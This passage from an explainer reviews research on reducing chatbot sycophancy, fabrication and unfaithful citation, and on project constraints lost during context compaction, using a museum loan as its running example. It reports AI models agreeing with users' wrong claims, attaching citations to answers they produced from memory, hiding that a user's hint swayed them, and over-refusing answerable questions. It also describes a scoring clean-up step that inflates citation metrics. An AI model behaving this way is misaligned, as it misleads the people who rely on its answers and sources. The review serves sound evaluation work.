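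The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. It suggests that developers instruct the model to rephrase the user's input as a question. The curator could add a similar line to the project's standing instructions: "If I state a fact about the exhibition, turn it into a question and answer it from the files."

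For the loan, an open question such as "How long does the loan last?" is probably better than a yes/no question such as "Does the loan last six months?", which still contains the wrong figure and could bias the search. If the curator assumes the six-month term in a question about something else, rewriting the question helps only if it makes that assumption explicit.

Rewriting a claim as a question can also discard evidence. If the curator writes "The lender signed an amendment last week", changing this to "Did the lender sign an amendment?" removes the only evidence that the amendment exists, and the model can't find the answer in the files. The model should rewrite only claims it can check against the files, and treat news from the curator as new information.

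The study covered single messages on topics with no correct answer. It did not test whether rewriting makes a model more accurate about something like a loan term, or whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

### How reliable plain instructions are

Two other studies tested plain instructions against sycophancy, with less encouraging results. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far a user's hint moves a model's answer. They gave six models the same contested question twice, once with a hint towards "yes" and once with a hint towards "no". Their score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is:

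S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user hints yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user hints no)

If a model answers yes 60% of the time after the first hint and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the hints make no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to go against them.

Bhalla and Gligorić told the models "Do not be sycophantic" and instructed them not to let the user's premise influence the answer. The instructions lowered the score for some models but raised it for Llama 4 Scout. They were least effective when the user sounded certain, which is when the curator would most need them.

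A longer procedure worked better. Guided by ten worked examples, the model first identified what the user was suggesting, then considered how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then how it would answer with no suggestion. Llama's score for moderately confident users fell from 0.97 to 0.07. It had been about nine times as likely to say yes when the user hinted yes, but with the procedure the hint made little difference. Gemma 3 4B improved less and still scored 0.37 when the user sounded certain.

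The comparison gives the longer procedure an advantage, though, because it let the models reason before answering, while the plain instruction required a one-word reply. Some of the improvement may have come from that reasoning, or from the examples, and not from considering the opposite view. Many current chatbots reason before answering anyway, so a plain instruction might work better in them than it did here.

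Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, found that telling a model to judge independently reduced sycophancy, but by very different amounts in different tests. They tested nine open-weight models with eight versions of each prompt, including one with this instruction. In a check on part of the data, the instruction reduced agreement with users' unsupported assumptions by 19.6 percentage points. When users described behaviour that a Reddit forum had condemned, it reduced the models' approval by only 4.2 points. Two rewordings of the instruction had similar effects, averaging 18.2 and 2.9 points respectively.

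A request for reassurance had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising agreement by 22.4 points on the first task and 15.3 on the second. If the curator writes "Please tell me this plan makes sense", that sentence may increase approval more than a standing instruction reduces it.

These three studies used different models, tasks and wordings, so they cannot show which phrasing is best. Together they suggest that a plain instruction usually lowers sycophancy somewhat but can raise it in some models, and that changing how the user words the claim lowers it more.

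### When the model disputes a user who is right

An instruction to doubt the user can make a model overcorrect. In Bhalla and Gligorić's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned against confident users. Its average score when users sounded certain was −0.35, which means it said yes less than half as often to users who were sure the answer was yes as to users who were sure it was no. With the longer procedure, the score was −0.37. The paper reports that the plain instruction made both Haiku and Claude Opus 4.6 overcorrect, although its results section describes Opus as still slightly sycophantic under that instruction.

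The questions in that test had no agreed answers, so going against the user was not necessarily a mistake. Contradicting a curator who correctly said that the loan lasts 90 days would be. The other two studies could easily miss this kind of mistake. *SyPS* counted agreement only where the researchers considered it unjustified, so a model that disagreed with everyone would have scored perfectly. Dubois and colleagues scored sycophancy but not accuracy, and recommend testing whether answers stay factual when the remedies are in use.

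How much overcorrection matters depends on how often the user is right. Suppose the curator makes 100 factual claims, of which 95 are correct. If an instruction makes the model catch four errors instead of two, but also dispute four correct claims, it adds twice as many needless objections as corrections. This could still be worthwhile if checking an objection takes a minute and an uncaught error wastes an hour, because the curator would lose four minutes and save two hours. But people may stop reading objections that are usually wrong, and then they would miss the correct ones too.

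Bhalla and Gligorić found some signs that a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim while it followed the longer procedure, and its answers still changed with the evidence. They tested only one model this way, and Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that many methods for making models resist users also make them respond less to good corrections.

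It is therefore safer for the curator to tie disagreement to the files: "Check my factual claims against the project files. If a file contradicts me, tell me what it says. If it agrees with me, carry on." Unlike "Don't just agree with me", this gives the model a reason to accept 90 days as well as to reject six months.

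## Making the model mark what its sources do not support

The curator's files do not name the exhibition's insurer, so a chatbot asked for the name should say that the files do not give it. Users and developers can get this behaviour in five main ways. The table shows what each should produce when it works.

| Method | What goes in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | An instruction to say when the files lack an answer | "The files do not name an insurer" |
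| Quotations first | An instruction to copy out the relevant passages before answering | No passage with a name, so no name |
| Citations | An instruction to cite a passage for every claim | No name, since there is no passage to cite |
| Labels | An instruction to mark each statement as quoted, inferred or invented | Any suggested name marked "invented" |
| Second pass | The finished answer and the passages it cites | Any unsupported name flagged or removed |

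### Permission to say "not in the sources"

The simplest method is to add one sentence to the standing instructions. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* with three-part questions and a short reference text that covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the text covers only the first two. Two models answered 30 such cases five times each, first without the added sentence and then with it. The sentence told them to answer only from the text and to say which parts it did not cover.

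| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parts answered anyway, no instruction | 71% | 90% |
| Missing parts answered anyway, with the instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered, with the instruction | 0% | 7% |

This is a large effect for one sentence, and it held up when a stronger model judged the same answers (2% and 9% instead of 0% and 6%). But one person wrote all the cases, and the texts were short. In Roig's tests, most models fabricated more as the documents grew longer.

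The remaining errors were subtler. The models often overstated the text, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into an unqualified statement that the required score is 6.5. The stronger judge found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. If a project email said that the lender "usually" approves images within a week, a chatbot could drop the "usually" and still appear to be working from the files.

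Permission to abstain can also make a model too cautious. In a 50-question test from *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a similar instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Telling a model to abstain works much less well when a passage points to a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a false answer and mixed them with other retrieved text. Three small models, told explicitly to abstain when necessary, still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Adding a check for conflicts cut the share of questions answered to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers.

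### Passages that do not settle the question

Giving a model documents without permission to abstain can make it less likely to admit that it lacks an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient.

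The team compared how often three models abstained with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this fall is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

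A strict rule to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would lose some correct answers. The models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly anyway, mostly because they already knew the answer, and sometimes because a yes/no question gave them an even chance. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a rating of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%. The strict rule suits the curator better for private facts, which a model cannot have learned in training.

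### When silence scores better than a guess

Whether a model should answer depends on how sure it is and how much a mistake costs. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to score:

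p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should not answer. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

At t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing can only help a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds no insurer can still only gain points by naming one. Kalai and colleagues also point out that no increase in model size or search ability will bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer that the model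 could find.

The curator could set the threshold in the standing instructions by asking for answers only above 75% confidence. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the number in such an instruction has little effect on when small models answer. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on short factual questions. The study used an equivalent scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t points for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold.

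At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. The models were responding to the option to abstain, and they overused it, since they answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly when Moon told them never to abstain.

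Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, so size may help. Moon reports that four leading commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' own test abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored worse than a model that never answered. Plain permission to abstain therefore seems more useful to the curator than a percentage.

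### Quotations before the answer

Another instruction tells the model to copy out the relevant passages first and then answer from them. OpenAI's sample instruction for ChatGPT Enterprise is similar and asks for the exact text behind each answer. The curator, or a simple program, can then check the quotes by searching the file for them.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages copied word for word. Its prompt tells the model to return an empty list if no passage supports an answer. Asked the curator's question, it might return a clause that requires the museum to insure the painting but doesn't name a company. A system like this cannot invent an insurer as long as the software checks that the passages are exact copies. It can still mislead by omitting something, such as the clause that cuts the loan to 60 days.

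A model that also writes an answer may alter the quotation, or quote accurately and draw the wrong conclusion. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) reports both errors in a test where four language models had to support their answers with quotations from public records. Depending on the model, 1% to 30% of the cited answers contained a quotation that was not verbatim. Among answers whose quotations were all genuine, only 49% to 73% were correct.

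A search for the quoted words would catch the altered quotations but none of the wrong conclusions. Suppose the chatbot accurately quotes "the Borrower shall insure the Work" and then names a company. The quotation is on the right subject but doesn't include the company's name. The curator needs to check that the quotation contains the fact given in the answer.

### A citation for each claim

Citations attach a source to every claim, which makes it possible to measure how well a whole answer is supported. Researchers use two measures:

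- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.

Suppose the chatbot's summary of the loan makes ten claims. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Recall is 6/10 = 60%, and precision is 6/8 = 75%.

Precision and recall can change independently. If the model deleted the two faulty citations but kept the claims, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%, although the answer would be no better supported. If the model added an insurer's name without a citation, only recall would fall. If it added the name and cited the loan agreement for it, both would fall.

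Neither measure weights claims by importance. An answer with nine well-cited dates and one invented insurer has a recall of 90%. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a model was asked how long a character was in a coma. The model cited three passages for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for its answer, "three months".

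Developers can also raise the scores without making the sources support the text any better. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a clean-up step that repairs badly formatted and missing citations so that the competition's scoring program will count them. By the paper's own account, the step does not check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

Some systems write citations along with the answer, and others add them to a finished draft. Saxena, Padia and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) and found a trade-off between how many claims had citations and how many citations were correct. Retrieval quality mattered most in both approaches.

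### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the cited passage, and the finished text looks the same either way. A chatbot asked when a painter was born might recall the year from its training and then cite an uploaded catalogue that happens to give the same year. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. They use the term post-rationalisation for attaching a passage to an answer the model already had.

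A curator who opens the catalogue and finds the year there has confirmed the answer, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model took its answer from the source it cites, matters more to someone who takes the citation as a sign that the model follows the files, because a model that answers from memory will give the same year even when the catalogue has a different one.

When a separate step adds citations to a finished answer, they cannot show which sources the model used. Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations that a model writes itself are any better. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, pasted it into a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model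 had not cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got lower figures. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. When they altered relevant passages that the model had not cited before, it cited the altered passage instead for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions.

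Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same passages without the planted words. This control matters most for passages the model had already cited for another claim. The model cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer with the planted words and all of them without, so the planted words do not explain the high rate. The gap between 57% in one study and 9% to 15% in the other is harder to explain, because the studies used different models and scoring. Three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B to give correct answers cited no more faithfully than the original model, so rewarding accuracy does not seem to fix the problem.

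Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from the passages. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages. A model that used the passages would give the false fact, so a model that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims, even though the passages no longer contained the original fact.

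These rates depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was only two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. Answering from memory is also reasonable when a document contains an absurd date. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, more usefully gave both the date in the passage and the one from memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

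Leaving out a needed citation may be a more common fault. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) reports a similar test on 418 answers that each combined several facts. Only 1.5% of the citations were to passages that had no effect on the answer, but 20.7% of the passages the answer depended on were not cited. The uncited passages often linked two facts. If the chatbot worked out the painting's return date from the 90-day clause and an opening date in the brief, it might cite only the clause. The curator could then confirm the 90 days without noticing that the opening date had changed.

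### Labels for quoted, inferred and invented content

The curator's standing instructions already ask the chatbot to mark anything it makes up. A fuller version would ask it to label statements as quoted, inferred or invented. It would label "The museum must insure the painting" as quoted, "the policy must last at least 90 days" as inferred, and a made-up company name as invented. A text search can check the quoted label, but the accuracy of the other two depends on whether the model can identify where its statements came from.

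*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a related ability, reporting when a user's suggestion had determined their answer. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming the information it had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and then gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats.

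Eleven leading models scored between 50% and 66% on balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This measure averages how often a model acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced it and how often it left out one that had not. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

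So if the chatbot agrees that the loan lasts six months, it will probably not disclose that it agreed because the curator said so. Spelling out the test in the instructions helped little. Training helped much more, raising four open models to between 85% and 90%. But training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages.

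Marking an invented insurer should be easier for a model than reporting influence, because it only has to notice that the name is not in the files, rather than work out what it would have answered under other conditions. Mohammadi's results suggest that models can often do this when told to. The distinction between "quoted" and "inferred" is less dependable, because people and models disagree about when a paraphrase claims more than its source. In Mohammadi's last check, his labels matched the judging model's on only 20 of 30 parts, and the stronger judge's on 22. Two labels, "in the files" with a quotation and "not in the files", would probably serve the curator better than three.

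### Checking each claim in a second pass

In a second pass, a model or program checks whether each claim is supported by its cited passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that, when the cited passage does not support the claim, moves the citation to another supplied passage that does. If there is none, the system marks the claim as unverified and leaves it for a person to review, which is what should happen to a claim about an invented insurer.

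Automatic citation checkers still make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on a deliberately hard set in which only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The models' F1 scores for judging support were between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1, too close to identify a best model. They did better at judging whether a source was on the right topic, scoring 0.70 to 0.91.

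Results also vary with the material. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a frontier model called Astra checked 45 claims from each of 11 datasets. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88%, and a higher reasoning setting made little difference. Some datasets had fewer than ten unsupported claims, so the individual figures are rough. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which way a checker errs. *GauntletScore* (2026) gives an example of two checkers that had similar scores but erred in opposite directions. A lenient checker would accept the invented insurer, and a strict one might flag the genuine 90-day term.

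A checker can fail even on a plain contradiction. Abbas and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another could not distinguish claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their data fit this explanation poorly. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the date in the answer, so the checker missed visible mismatches.

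The checker also needs the right evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 claims under three conditions. The model judged 87.3% correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. Accuracy fell less on a second set of 55 claims, from 69.1% without evidence to 60.0% with the search results. Those claims were about public matters, which training can cover, unlike the contents of a private contract.

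Checks must also compare the model's claims with the original file, because notes and running summaries can contain errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in a system where one model researches a topic and another writes the report. In one case, the researching model invented a software procedure and cited the real manual for it. In another, unsupported statistics passed from the research notes into the report with their citation attached, and a comparison of the two found nothing wrong because they matched.

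Stricter instructions can help a model check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models checking legal citations accepted passages that were merely on the same topic as the claim, and invented reasons why they supported it. With a stricter prompt, the models caught more of the hard cases, by 10 to 28 percentage points on one dataset and 7 to 36 on another. The prompt instructed them to look for any quoted words on the cited page, and to describe the page as expressly stating something only if it did. The curator's prompt could include a similar instruction: "For each claim, quote the words that support it. A passage on the same subject is not enough."

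A poorly chosen checker can penalise a chatbot for saying that it lacks information. Mohammadi scored 20 answers with RAGAs, the automatic measure of faithfulness, and none got full marks, although he had judged five of them free of unsupported claims. RAGAs counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the reference text did not contain them. Software that deleted every sentence a checker rejected could therefore remove the chatbot's correct statement that the files do not name an insurer.

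### Whether people open the citations

These checks don't help if the curator ignores the results, and most people seem to ignore citations. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot, but participants still hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Participants' satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

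Citations may also raise trust even when people don't read them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which showing sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the chatbot's response more credible. A false citation after the insurer's name could therefore do more harm than the name alone.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tracked which citations people checked in 1,976 chatbot answers and found that people who checked more trusted the answers less. People who checked random citations trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. The study cannot show that checking caused the distrust, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

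It makes more sense for the curator to check the claims where a mistake would be expensive, such as the loan term and anything about insurance, than to open every citation. Asking the model for a short quotation beside each of these claims would make checking quicker, and users in the 2026 study hovered over references more often than they clicked through to the source.

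## What running summaries keep, lose and add

The lender must approve every image, but the curator said so only in conversation. Once compaction begins, this condition will stay in context only if the model includes it in the running summary and in every later one.

### Why models do worse in long conversations

Models often use a conversation poorly even when all of it still fits in the context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and summarising documents, into small pieces. They gave 15 models the instructions either whole or through a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per message. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces.

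In another condition, the models received all the pieces as a list in one message and did 95% as well as with the original instruction. The loss therefore came mostly from spreading the information over several messages, and little of it from the new wording. The models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those early answers.

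Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, and all five did worse when the information came in stages. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B.

The loss seems smaller when a model can draw on documents. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them using one of seven retrieval methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when each search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. If the curator asks "How long can we keep it?", a search based on that message alone leaves out the painting. The true loss may be larger, because the study scored the best answer in each conversation, which gave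 models several attempts when the question came in pieces.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the next. But follow-up questions may simply be harder, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments that kept the task the same.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse when a request is revealed gradually. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that users leave out details, models fill them in with what an average user would want, and neither larger models nor better training can recover what the user never said. That may be true early in a conversation, but in Laban and Hayashi's test the user could eventually supply every detail, and models answered well when given the same details in a single message. *Found in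 Conversation* (2026) also weakens the claim about training. It describes training five models to handle gradually revealed requests, using their own answers to the full requests as a guide, and concludes that training can largely close the gap.

Restating the request helps, but where the user restates it matters. Laban and Hayashi tested this with GPT-4o on four of their tasks:

| How GPT-4o received the request | Average score |
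|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 |
| In pieces, listed in one message | 90.9 |
| In pieces over several messages | 59.1 |
| Same, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 65.3 |
| Same, with one final message repeating everything | 76.6 |

Restating every requirement at the end of the old conversation recovered about half the loss, while giving the same list in a new conversation avoided nearly all of it. If a long chat about the catalogue is going badly, the curator should probably start a new one and put every requirement in the first message.

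A fresh conversation also leaves out the model's earlier replies, and losing them can help or harm its answers. Li and colleagues replaced all of these replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write their final answers again. On tasks marked right or wrong, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Some answers would have changed on any second run, but the average effect also varied by task. Scores rose 22 points on calling software functions and fell 13 points on writing code, where earlier replies probably contained useful work.

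A running summary could therefore improve the model's answers as well as save space. It would need to collect the curator's requirements in one place, keep the useful work and drop the mistaken guesses.

### How one summary becomes the next

Compaction is a repeated update. After the first summary, the model writes each new one from the previous summary and the exchanges since then:

new summary = C(old summary, new exchanges)

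C stands for the model's act of summarising. The right-hand side does not include the original conversation, so if the first summary omits the lender's condition, the second cannot restore it unless the curator mentions it again. An error in the first summary can also pass into the second, where it looks like part of the record.

Summaries also grow much more slowly than the conversations they replace. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, tested four open models and found that summaries averaged 981 tokens for inputs of about 2,000 tokens (48% of the original) and 3,015 tokens for inputs of about 98,000 (3%). Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference to its length.

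A model can also produce different summaries of the same conversation from the same instruction. One summary might include the lender's condition while another leaves it out. Cim and colleagues summarised each text ten times and found that, for all four models, the summaries varied more for the longest texts than for the shortest.

There are two main alternatives to rewriting the whole record. In a project notes file, the user or the model edits individual lines. A store of exact facts keeps each fact separately outside the conversation, and the software looks facts up as needed.

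| | Running summary | Project notes file | Store of exact facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it changes | The model rewrites all of it | The user or model edits single lines | The software adds or replaces single records |
| What reaches the model | The whole summary | The whole file, or passages that retrieval selects | Only the records that a lookup finds |
| Main risk | Details disappear or change | Nobody adds the condition, or an old line stays | The lookup misses the record |

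A notes file keeps its advantage only while edits stay small. If the curator asks the chatbot to tidy the whole file, it may rewrite every line, and the file will have the same weakness as a running summary.

### How project conditions disappear

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested whether project constraints survive repeated compaction. They placed 20 constraints in a simulated 88-turn conversation about a software project. Each constraint appeared once, in passing, and differed from what a model would normally assume. One was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. Another was to avoid the popular database Redis because the client had vetoed it.

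A model summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised again. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 1% | 53% |

If the same share had survived each round, that share would be the cube root of 0.46:

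0.46^(1/3) ≈ 0.77, or 77% per round

The actual losses varied from round to round. The first round kept 91% of the constraints, the second kept 68% of those that remained, and the third kept 74% of those left after the second. A curator who checked only the first summary would find it nearly complete and might trust the later ones too much.

The lender's condition is the same kind of constraint, since the curator mentioned it once and it differs from what a model would probably assume. If it survived at the average rate in this test, 77% per round, it would have a 46% chance of lasting three rounds and about a 27% chance of lasting five. These are rough estimates, because summaries are more likely to keep some conditions than others and a different product may summarise better.

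After losing a constraint, the model continued confidently with the default. In the museum project, the curator might ask for a poster schedule and get one that sends the poster straight from the designer to the printer. Checking the schedule against the files would not reveal the missing step.

A direct question may be safer. In a separate test, Zahn and Chana had a model compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs into a short summary and then asked it about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12. So if the curator asked who must approve the images, the chatbot might admit it had no record of this, but a request for a poster schedule wouldn't prompt it to do so.

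The 40% recall in that test is hard to believe, because a summary of about 3,000 characters, or 1.5 per fact, could hardly have contained 800 exact values. In another of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly after only five-fold compression. The experiment on project constraints is more convincing because it averages results over five runs, but it covers only one simulated conversation.

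Zahn and Chana were also proposing an alternative to summaries, "Knowledge Objects", which are records with a subject, a relation, a value and provenance. One could store the condition as "exhibition images, need approval from, lender", with a note that the curator said so. In their tests of compaction, this store kept everything, because nothing rewrites the records. But someone still has to save the condition, and the software has to look it up. A request for a poster schedule might not prompt a search about image approval. When the researchers worded questions awkwardly, the system found the right record only 80% of the time.

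Other work supports the finding that omission is the main problem. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied models that write code or search the web over many steps. Omissions caused roughly 90% of the failures they traced to compaction, and the rest involved added or altered content. In one case, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the code broke. A summary could similarly widen or narrow the lender's condition, for instance by changing "every image" to "images of the painting".

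*Slipstream* also tests a way to catch such errors. The model keeps working from the full conversation while a summary is being written, and a judging model then checks whether the summary contains what the model relied on in those steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. However, the check covers only a few steps, so it could miss the loss of the lender's condition if the curator doesn't need it until weeks later.

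### How a plan comes to look like a fact

Summaries can also contain things that nobody said, partly because models are instructed to write more than a record of events. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 of these instructions, called compaction prompts, from widely used agent systems, which let a model carry out tasks over many steps. Of the 29 prompts, 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. With such a prompt, the model has to work out what should happen next while it condenses what has happened, and it puts both in the same summary.

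Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries in summaries from one such system, OpenClaw. The tasks came from AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps. A judging model counted an entry as supported if the entry drew on an app's output or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries without support |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
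| Open tasks | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

These figures are upper limits, because the judge tended to reject entries that did have support. The user's original instruction also did not count as a source, since the model could still read it after compaction. That exclusion probably explains much of the 86.1%. In a labelled sample, about 91% of the unsupported entries were correct, almost the same as the 92% for supported ones.

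The wrong entries led to many failures, though. The researchers traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the model was acting on a specific entry in the summary, and app outputs supported only four of those entries. Language models did the tracing under written rules, so the counts may contain some errors.

In one failed task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the right change was to mark meditation "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out. After compaction, this misreading looked the same as a fact from the log, and the model deleted the line.

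The same problem could arise if the curator asks for a plan for "the deadline" and the model guesses that this means the painting's return. The summary might then list "Finish the work plan for the painting's return" as an open task, and the model could later treat its own guess as the curator's choice.

To fix this, Min and Chen delete every entry that the judge finds unsupported and leave the others unchanged. They tested this with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that a model completed in all three attempts.

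| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Summary with unsupported entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Removing the entries helped in all four cases, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But on AppWorld, both models still did better with the full history. The method also removed some useful entries. In one task it deleted a correct note that a message should go only to newly registered people, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three attempts.

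The result also depended on who checked the summary. When the model that wrote the summary also checked it, the checked summary did worse than the ordinary one in three of the four cases. Asking a chatbot to clean up its own notes is therefore less reliable than having the curator or a separate model check them.

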